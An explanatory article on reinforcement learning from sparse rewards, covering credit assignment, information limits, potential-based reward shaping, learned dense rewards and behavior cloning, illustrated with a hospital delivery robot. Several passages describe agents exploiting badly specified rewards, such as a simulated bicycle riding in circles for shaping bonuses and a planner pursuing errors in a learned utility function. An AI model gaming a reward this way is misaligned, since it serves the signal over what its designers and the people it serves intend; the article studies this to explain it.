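# Learning utility functions from sparse rewards: demonstrations, prior knowledge and other denser supervision

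## What a sparse reward is and why learning from it is slow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts. In many tasks that number is zero at nearly every step, and researchers then call the reward sparse. A chess program is rewarded at the end of the game according to whether it has won, and a language model that reasons for thousands of words about a mathematics problem is rewarded according to whether its final answer is right. For more than sixty years, researchers have looked for denser kinds of supervision to supplement or replace sparse rewards, such as rewards for partial progress, demonstrations by experts, or knowledge the agent has before it starts. They do this partly to speed up learning and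 partly because the reward is supposed to represent something people want, and a single, rarely given number leaves much of that unspecified.

### Reward, value and utility

For example, suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, past 20 junctions. At each junction it turns left or right. One turn is correct, and the other leads to a dead end, which ends the attempt. A scanner at the ward desk sends the robot a reward of 1 when a box arrives, and the reward at every other step is 0.

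One attempt is an *episode*. The robot's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, a state being the robot's position and whatever else bears on what happens next. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* is the return to expect from a given state if the robot goes on following its policy. In symbols close to those of Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

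Zₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

v(s) = E[Zₜ | Sₜ = s]

q(s, a) = E[Zₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Here Z is the return, E is the average over all random outcomes, and q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action, q(s, a) − v(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state.

Suppose the robot flips a coin at every junction. Without discounting, the value of the last junction is 1/2, the value of the one before it is 1/4, and the value of the first is 1 in 1,048,576. Under a policy that always takes the correct turn, every junction has a value of 1. The reward for reaching any junction is 0 under both policies.

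The hospital wants the right patient to get the right medicine, intact and on time, and doesn't care about either number for its own sake. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how good they are in themselves. Under the hospital's utility function, an empty box at the desk is worth nothing, even though the scanner sends a 1 for it. A robot waiting at the last junction has no utility either, however high its value, because value measures what a state leads to.

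### Why designers have to learn the utility function

*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that nobody can write down a utility function for a complex goal. If the hospital could write its own into the robot, it would not need the scanner. The essay criticizes a familiar picture in AI safety, an agent built around a fixed utility function. The agent generates plans, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out the plan with the highest score. The planning code is short, but the utility function it calls is hard to write because it has to return a consistent score for any possible future. Millidge calls this function a utility oracle and tries to design one for the stock example of a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

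The function could score either what the machine's sensors observe or the machine's internal estimate of the state of the world. To score observations, the designers must know in advance what success looks like through a camera. The machine would also score well for looking at paperclips and badly for turning away to make more, and any new or broken sensor would distort the scores. Scoring the internal estimate avoids the problem of turning away, since the estimate can include paperclips out of view. But the estimate changes its form as the machine learns, and a function written for the old form may not fit the new one. The designers would also have to understand, before building it, how a system more intelligent than themselves represents the world. Millidge concludes that in practice designers will collect examples of situations with scores attached and fit a function to them by supervised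 learning. He concedes that this doesn't prove it is impossible to write the function by hand. Chess and Go are exceptions, because the rules define both the pieces and what counts as winning. Even in these games, a program that plans ahead needs some estimate, learned or handmade, of how good an unfinished position is.

Readers objected less to Millidge's claim that learning is necessary than to what he built on it. One complaint was that the essay conflates reward, reward models and utility functions. A reward is a signal that changes the agent during training, a reward model predicts that signal, and a utility function describes consistent preferences. Millidge had said that the essay treats reward and utility as the same, since one can construct a reward that represents any finite utility function. This is true, but it helps only someone who already has the utility function. Another reader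 noted that AIXI, the theoretical agent the essay uses as its model of the fixed-utility design, receives its reward through an input channel and learns to predict it, so it has no built-in utility function.

Another objection concerns safety. A planner searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the inputs on which a learned function is wrong. Millidge expected the resulting behavior to be incoherent, which would limit how much an agent with a faulty utility function could do. The reply was that optimal decisions are coherent with respect to any utility function, even a broken one, so the agent might competently pursue something nobody intended. The reply seems logically right, though how real learned functions fail is an empirical question. None of these objections makes a hard-coded function workable, so designers still have to make do with scanners or something they train.

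### Finding the reward

A robot that flips a coin at each of 20 junctions reaches the desk about once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until then every return is 0, so the robot can't learn from the rewards which turns are better. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem of *exploration* with the same construction, a chain of N states in which one action moves the agent forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last state has a reward. The number of episodes that an undirected learner needs grows exponentially with N. The paper compares the chain to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game well known for being hard for agents for this reason.

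Learning is slow partly because the robot chooses its turns by coin flip. A robot that remembered its dead ends and always took the turn it had not yet tried would know the route after at most 20 failures. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), by Ian Osband and colleagues, makes the same point more generally. On a similar chain of length N, an agent that is optimistic about untried actions learns the best policy within N episodes. "Dithering", or mixing random actions into the ones the agent currently prefers, is far less efficient, though it was the most widely used method. An earlier paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), counts a chain as learned after 100 perfect episodes and gives a conservative lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes for any agent that explores without looking several steps ahead. For a chain of 31 states, that is again more than a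 million. In the paper's experiments, only bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them through a whole episode, performed well as the chains grew longer.

Remembering dead ends works when the agent can recognize a place it has been before. In a task such as writing a thousand-line program, hardly any two attempts pass through the same states, so almost every state is new. It helps more to start with an agent that already makes good choices more often. If the robot already turned correctly nine times out of ten, it would get all 20 turns right and reach the desk in about one in eight attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

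### Crediting the right step

An agent that finds a reward still has to work out which of its actions caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this problem of *credit assignment* to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They illustrate it with an agent that makes several choices in a row, where only the first determines whether it reaches the rewarding square. The later choices also precede the reward, and are closer to it in time, so a single success doesn't show that only the first choice mattered. *SpikeCredit* (2026) similarly notes that many step-by-step accounts of what mattered are compatible with one outcome. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of credit, and most methods use the action value q as a proxy.

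Exploration can be hard when credit assignment is easy, and vice versa. The corridor is very hard to explore, but credit is easy to assign because one success means all 20 turns were correct. For the opposite case, suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries in a shift. Each independently goes well (+1) or badly (−1) with equal chance, and the hospital reports only the day's total. Reward is plentiful, but hard to credit to any one delivery. Suppose that on the first delivery, taking the lift always brings +1 and taking the ramp always brings −1. The choice changes the total by 2, while the other 99 deliveries add noise with a standard deviation of √99, or about 10.

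An average over n shifts has a standard error of roughly 10/√n, so reducing the error of each average to 0.5 takes about 400 shifts with the lift and another 400 with the ramp. If the hospital reported on every delivery separately, one try of each would be enough. Longer episodes require more shifts. At 1,000 deliveries per shift, the same precision takes about 4,000 shifts for each option. However, if the robot varies all its choices independently, the same shifts can be used to evaluate all of them at once.

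### The policy-gradient update

The standard way of exploiting that consolation is the policy gradient. Its simplest form is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent acts out an episode, looks at the return, and makes every action it took more probable in proportion to that return. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, J(θ) is the expected return, and R is the return of the episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make the action taken at step t more likely. For a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the text so far is the state.

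Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from R, so that an episode better than usual makes its actions more likely and a worse one makes them less likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses a common method, which samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward. The result is an estimate of the whole answer's advantage, which every token in the answer shares.

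This rule relies on averaging and never identifies the action that mattered. An action that makes no difference appears in good and bad episodes alike, so the updates to its probability cancel in the long run, while those for a helpful action add up. The 400 shifts are needed for this cancelling to happen. When success is rare, the samples may all have the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 samples contains no success about 85% of the time. Every reward then equals the mean, and the update from that problem is zero.

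Supervised learning from a worked solution uses almost the same formula as the policy gradient. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the two side by side. Both sum the log-probabilities of tokens, but supervised learning takes the tokens from the solution and gives each a weight of 1, while the policy gradient takes them from the model's own output and gives them all the weight R.

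A pass-or-fail reward also can't distinguish between policies that always succeed, however many episodes are run. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a toy model with five possible answers, three of them correct, with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the proportions among the right ones (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) earns the maximum expected reward of 1. So does a policy that always gives the first correct answer, and so do infinitely many others, and REINFORCE has no mechanism for preferring any of them. Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, this singles out the policy that keeps the proportions. Dymetman argues that real networks, which cannot represent that policy exactly, tend instead to collapse onto a handful of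 answers. In the hospital, the scanner would send a 1 for either of two routes that reach the desk, even if one of them runs through intensive care at night.

### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an episode can teach. If the agent passes a test with probability p, the result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, because a result that one could have predicted is no news. A teacher who shows the agent the correct answer, to which the agent had given probability p, supplies −log₂ p bits.

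| Chance of passing | Pass-or-fail result, bits | Correct answer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Above a pass rate of one half, the pass-or-fail result is the more informative of the two, but much of training can take place far below that rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that, if scaling laws hold, each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 then takes as much computation as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and for most of the way the results carry almost no information. Patel inferred that a model must reach a respectable pass rate by other means before reinforcement learning can do much for it. Millidge, returning to the subject in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information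 Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), calls that inference absolutely correct.

Learning from a sparse reward is even less efficient when episodes are long, because the reward's information is spread over more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the effect in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and each new token still supplies about 3 bits once the model has learned most of what is predictable. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an episode takes a million tokens, which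 would mean less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord adds several caveats to these figures. They are upper limits, and a learner may fall short of them in pretraining too. A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Scores for partial success could raise the limit, though perhaps by only a few useful bits. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a model succeeded at its task is nearly always relevant to that task, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

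Experiments with very small updates support the last caveat. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits of information. They reasoned that so little information should fit into a small adapter, a set of added weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. The smallest adapter of the type they used has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with those 13 parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same parameters reached 83%.

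Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presents its answers, because another table in the same paper, which takes its baseline from a different team's evaluation, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues also mention that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Formatting is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since scores also rose on harder tests, for example from 3.3% to 16% on the 2024 AIME competition problems.

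### Why a few bits can be enough

Millidge proposes an explanation and labels it speculative. Pretraining supplies many bits, but most concern the next token and have little to do with any particular task, while the few bits the reward supplies all concern success. According to Millidge, supervised training on a model's own successful episodes does worse in practice than the policy gradient, even though it computes an error for every token. If only the number of bits mattered, it should do much better. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that a demonstration does not mark which of its features matter, so the learner has to absorb them all.

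The explanation also accounts for where the method fails. A few well-aimed bits are enough for a model that is already close to the wanted behavior, but would never be enough to learn a language from nothing. Agents trained on Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from the reward, which took an enormous amount of play. Language models are already pretrained, and trainers often add a stage of examples resembling the target task, so some attempts succeed from the start. On Millidge's account, this sidesteps exploration and leaves the general problem far from solved. The essay also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. The hospital robot's reward accurately shows whether the scanner registered a box, but it is evidence about the patient's medicine only to the extent that the two are correlated.

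In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is used. An online version, *How well does RL scale*, adds that this poor scaling is consistent with how inefficiently reinforcement learning gains information.

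A reader objected that a constant inefficiency cannot make the slope shallower. Suppose performance grows as a·log C, where C is the computation used, and reinforcement learning makes effective use of only 1/k of it. Performance is then a·log C − a·log k, so the curve shifts down but keeps its slope a. A shallower slope requires an inefficiency that grows during training, and the reader named lengthening episodes as one likely source. Ord replied that he had meant the link qualitatively, granted that it did not have quite the right shape to explain the results, and agreed that longer episodes were part of the answer. The length of the answers from DeepSeek's R1 model grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total computation then grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in computation allows only ten times as many steps. This halves the slope,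 which would explain part of the gap Ord had estimated. A straight line may not be the right description anyway. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, fits S-shaped curves that level off.

### Where the missing information can come from

The three main families of remedy differ in where the extra information comes from. With intermediate rewards, it comes from the designer. A reward at every junction lets the robot learn 20 choices one at a time, instead of relying on a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. But a carelessly chosen reward can make some other behavior earn more reward than delivering medicine. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding rewards in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

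A robot can learn the route by imitating an expert. One demonstration shows which option to take at each of the 20 two-way choices, so it provides 20 bits of information, whereas an attempt made by flipping coins provides an average of 0.00002 bits. However, the robot cannot tell from one demonstration which of the expert's habits are part of the task.

Prior knowledge is what the learner believes before its first attempt, for example about buildings and routes or about what hospitals are for. It can raise the pass rate enough to make results informative, as pretraining does for reasoning models that are rewarded only for their final answers. It can also help the learner judge which of many possible utility functions people probably meant.

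## 1959–1999: passing reward back in time and adding intermediate rewards

Arthur Samuel's checkers program for the IBM 704 could learn during a game instead of waiting for the result. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains that the program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as mobility and control of the center. On each turn, it compared the score it had given the board on its previous turn with the score it now reached by looking several moves ahead. If the newer score was higher, the older one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in favor of the earlier position. A game averaged 68 moves, and about 20 of them changed the weights, whereas the result alone would have provided only one training signal. After 28 games, people who played the program described it as a better-than-average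 player, though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel noted in a footnote that his program, which learned by comparing its scores with later scores, could have settled on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then have agreed perfectly with every later score but had nothing to do with playing well. Samuel prevented this by fixing one feature by hand, the program's advantage in pieces. Although the program generated its own feedback on every move, Samuel still set its goal through the sign he gave this feature. With the opposite sign, it would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

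Because Samuel's program ignored small changes in score, it also credited the positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier positions that had laid the groundwork. Samuel extended the comparison back over more moves until the change in score was large enough to count. This helped, but it risked crediting positions that came too early.

Marvin Minsky discussed Samuel's program in 1961, when he stated the credit-assignment problem. If a win depends on a million decisions, he asked, can each receive a millionth of the credit? Minsky thought this could work only where the decisions contribute more or less independently. As a warning, he cited R. M. Friedberg's program, which tried to write 64-instruction programs by crediting each instruction whenever the whole program worked. Friedberg's program took about 1,000 times longer than random guessing would have. Crediting single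 instructions meant little because an instruction that helps in one program may be useless in another. Minsky agreed with Allen Newell, another founder of AI, that a learning program needs much more information from a game than the result, and that rewarding subgoals was the way to get it.

### Learning from the next prediction

Samuel's comparison of successive scores worked, but nobody had shown why. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) stated the idea as a general method and proved that, for a simple class of problems, it converges to the right predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts. A temporal-difference method raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast.

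For rewards, the simplest version of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the current estimate of a state's value, s′ is the next state, r is the reward on the way there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

If a robot in the hospital example already knows the turns but starts with every value at 0, then with α = 1/2 and no discounting, its estimates for the last five junctions before the ward desk are as follows after each trip.

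| Trip | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | Junction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

On the first trip, only the estimate for the junction next to the desk changes, because every other junction leads to a state whose value is still 0. On the second trip, the estimate for the junction before it moves toward 0.5, and each later trip reaches one junction further back. A robot that waited for the outcome and then moved every estimate halfway toward it would have all five at 0.5 after one trip and at 0.969 after five, so the temporal-difference rule is slower on this corridor. Sutton acknowledged this and pointed out that replaying a finished episode backwards removes the delay.

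The advantage appears when luck plays a part. In Sutton's example, a player has lost 90% of the time from a certain game position and so knows it is bad. The player then reaches it from a position never seen before and happens to win. A learner that uses only outcomes rates the new position as winning. A temporal-difference learner correctly rates it as bad because it led to the known bad position, whose long record is better evidence than one lucky game.

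Sutton tested this on a random walk over five states, where each step goes left or right with equal chance until the walk leaves at one end. The task was to predict, from each state, the probability of leaving on the right, which ranges from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each and varied a setting, λ, that controlled how far back each change in prediction reached. At λ = 0, only the latest prediction is adjusted, and at λ = 1, the corrections are the same as if the method had waited for the outcome. When the learner trained repeatedly on each set until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1 the largest. With a single pass through the data, the best value was around 0.3, because λ = 0 spreads information back too slowly.

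The learner fitted to the actual outcomes does worst because it minimizes its error on the walks it has seen. The λ = 0 learner ends up with the predictions one would calculate from the observed frequency of each step, which carry over better to new walks.

This depends on the state containing everything that affects the outcome. In Sutton's counterexample, a bad position always leads to victory when the player has come through the new one, so the method would wrongly lower its estimate of the new position. A hospital robot whose state records its location but not which box it picked up would make the same mistake, because it would assign the last junction the same value with either box.

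### What would otherwise have happened

Passing reward back along a chain of steps can credit steps that did not help. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began designing systems of many small rules that exchanged reward. Under his "bucket brigade", a rule that produced a good result passed part of its reward to the rule that had activated it, which did the same for the rule before it. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, describes how "parasite" rules caused the scheme to fail by collecting reward for activating useful rules that would have done just as well without them.

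Demski argues that assigning credit requires a model of what would otherwise have happened. Unlike a learner that makes predictions, which sees what it should have predicted, a learner that acts sees only what followed the action it took. It can't tell whether a reward of 5 is good or bad without knowing what the alternatives would have brought. A company whose profits fall, by contrast, knows enough about its production line and its market to trace the loss to a department, or to a recession that was nobody's fault.

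Reinforcement learning gets part of such a model from the value function. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy and the critic learns to predict the return. If the reward from an action plus the critic's new prediction exceeds its old prediction, the actor makes that action more likely. Researchers call this model-free because it doesn't predict the next state of the world. Demski replies that the critic still predicts how well things will go.

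The policy gradient from the previous section is a harder case for Demski, because it can use averaging instead of a critic. Demski tentatively suspects that this works only if the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of situation. Calling that assumption a "model" stretches the word, but a learner without an estimate of the alternatives does need more repetitions.

### Rewards for getting closer

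Minsky and Newell had recommended rewarding subgoals, which designers could do by hand. Designers called this *shaping*, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of training animals by rewarding simple steps toward a complex behavior.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that headed toward the goal and wasn't punished on the other half.

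Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. An agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

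The fault lies in the reward, so a better learning algorithm would only find the circle sooner. The designer meant the bonus as advice on how to reach the goal, but the algorithm maximizes it like any other reward. People who give feedback by hand can make the same error when they praise progress as if it were success. This is still a concern in robotics, where *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) warns that naively formulated rewards can conflict with the behavior the designer wants.

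### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give such advice safely. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which Klassen's slides explain, starts from a function Φ that assigns every state a number, its *potential*. The designer then adds to each step the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that the agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and vice versa.

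To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. For an episode of T steps, what remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, the first term vanishes. (In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. The same sum, taken from any state onward, gives

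v′(s) = v(s) − Φ(s)

q′(s, a) = q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Subtracting one from the other shows that the advantage of every action is unchanged, which also means that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

In Klassen's example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2, as before, but a step back now loses 1 + 3 = 4. The round trip loses 2, the same as it would without shaping. The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but it matters when the task has discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gains 3 from shaping on the step forward and loses only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the step back, so shaping again slightly rewards going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

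The rule that every ending has a potential of 0 also matters. Suppose the hospital robot's 20 junctions have potentials of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, while the desk and every dead end have 0. Each correct turn then earns 0.05, including the last, where the robot receives 1 from the scanner and loses 0.95. A wrong turn at junction 12 loses the 0.55 the robot had collected by then. A failed attempt therefore adds up to 0 and a delivery to 1, as in the original task. If the dead ends had the same potential as the junctions beside them, the robot would keep what it had collected, so failing later would earn it more.

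Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. The only other change that is safe in general is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to make other changes safely, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. For the safe form itself, Evan Porteus had established a similar result outside machine learning in 1975, according to the online course notes *Reward Shaping*.

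### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that the agent will find it sooner. The useful potentials are those close to the optimal value function. If Φ equals that function exactly, every state has a shaped value of 0. The best action in each state also has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who had that function would already know how to act and wouldn't need reinforcement learning.

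In practice designers use an approximation. Ng, Harada and Russell tested theirs on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They guessed that each attempt to move closer would bring the agent about 0.8 squares nearer the goal, so they set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. In a second grid the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number already collected. They report that the agent learned in substantially less time. However, the people who designed these potentials knew where the goal was and roughly how far each move would carry the agent. For a robot in an unfamiliar building or a program that has to prove a theorem, the distance to the goal is much of what we want the agent to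 learn.

In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed more exactly what a potential contributes. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and moves each one toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the best estimate available in the next state. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards, and another that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of its table. On the same step, the first learner's error is

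r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its error is the same. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction they stay Φ(s) apart. This gap is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate, and the two learners behave identically under all the usual ways of choosing actions.

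A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora points out that if this guess is too low, the learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal, while an optimistic guess keeps that number polynomial if actions have predictable results. The same optimism about untried actions solved the chain problems in the previous section.

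An agent trained with REINFORCE learns only from the return of the whole episode, and shaping changes that return only by the constant −Φ(s₀). The agent therefore gets no help from the 0.05 at each junction. To benefit from these intermediate rewards, it has to use rewards over shorter stretches of the episode or learn values.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which policies are optimal under the original reward, but for the same reason it preserves that reward's mistakes. If the scanner sends a 1 for an empty box, delivering empty boxes remains optimal under any potential. This kind of dense supervision can help an agent learn faster to maximize a utility function that the designer has already specified, but it can't teach the agent a better one.

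### Dividing up a return after the episode

Since good potentials are hard to write, later researchers tried to extract intermediate rewards from experience. RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, trains a neural network to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. When the prediction jumps, the agent gets a reward equal to the jump, in place of the reward at the end. If a robot needs a key to open a door an hour later, the prediction should jump when the robot picks up the key. The jumps add up to the final prediction minus the initial one, by the same telescoping as before. Later work on language models similarly uses a reward model's attention weights to divide its score among words.

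A prediction can also jump at something that merely goes along with success. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), put the counterfactual question directly: would the agent still have reached this reward if it had acted differently? They measure the contribution of action a in state s to a rewarding outcome u as

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The numerator is the probability that the agent had taken a, given that it later reached u. The denominator is the overall probability that it takes a. Suppose a robot picks up a key half the time and can open a door only with the key. It had picked up the key in every episode where the door opened, so picking up the key scores 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 and leaving it scores 0/0.5 − 1 = −1. If the robot also passes a plant on the left half the time, whether or not the door later opens, passing on the left scores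 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0.

An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, had used nearly the same ratio, but for reaching a particular *state* rather than a reward. Meulemans and his co-authors show that this fails because a detailed state contains traces of almost everything the agent did. A camera image at the door might reveal which side of the plant the robot had passed, and the choice of side would then seem essential for arriving at exactly that image. In the extreme case, where each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method reduces to REINFORCE and credits every action. Using the reward instead of the state discards the irrelevant detail. In a simplified setting with one decision and one final reward, they prove that this choice gives the least noisy estimates of any in their family.

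In the key-and-door task, the method kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while hindsight credit assignment and the other baselines got worse. Discounting, the usual way to reduce noise, works especially poorly over long delays. With γ = 0.99, an action 1,000 steps before a reward is credited with only about 0.00004 of that reward. However, the new method must learn its coefficients from episodes that contain rewards, so it cannot help an agent that has never opened the door.

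### Learning the intermediate rewards from stages and old data

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, ask the designer for less than a full potential and more than a final result. The designer writes short tests for which stage of a task a robot has reached. For opening a cabinet door there are two: whether the robot has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open enough. For each stage k, a network then learns to tell episodes that got past the stage from episodes that did not. The reward for arriving in a state of stage k is

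R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s′))

where Dₖ is the network's output and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. The second term can move the reward by at most a third, so any state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one. Within a stage, the reward is higher for states that resemble those on the way to the next.

Learning the reward saves considerable labor. A handmade reward for the cabinet task had more than 100 lines of code, with ten candidate terms and many constants to tune. Mu and colleagues trained rewards on some objects and reused them to teach new agents to handle others. The tasks were picking and placing things, opening cabinet doors and turning faucets, with more than 1,000 variants in all. The agents learned faster and performed better than with sparse rewards, and on some tasks the learned rewards did about as well as the handmade ones.

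The shaping theorem does not cover these rewards, because the robot earns them at every step it spends in a good state. If an episode ended as soon as the robot succeeded, it could collect more reward by holding the door almost open than by opening it. Even when the stages are ranked correctly, the designer has to prevent this through the rules of the episode, for instance by letting the robot keep earning the top reward after it succeeds.

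Stage tests are easy to write in a simulator, where every object's position is available, but harder elsewhere. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use recorded experience to compute dense rewards that guide the agent toward distant goals. They combine data collected for no particular task, which shows how the system moves, with a few expert demonstrations of the task, which show where it should go. They report substantially faster learning in continuous control tasks. The general data can be reused for each new task, but an expert still has to demonstrate that task.

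## 1989–2016: copying an expert's actions

If an expert has to demonstrate a task anyway, a learner can copy the expert's actions and do without a reward. Researchers call this *behavior cloning*. Each step of a demonstration is a labeled example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer, so a demonstration of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 pieces of supervision. The learner looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

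π̂ = arg max Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over all steps of all demonstrations. This is ordinary supervised learning. The learner doesn't have to explore, and it has no credit to assign.

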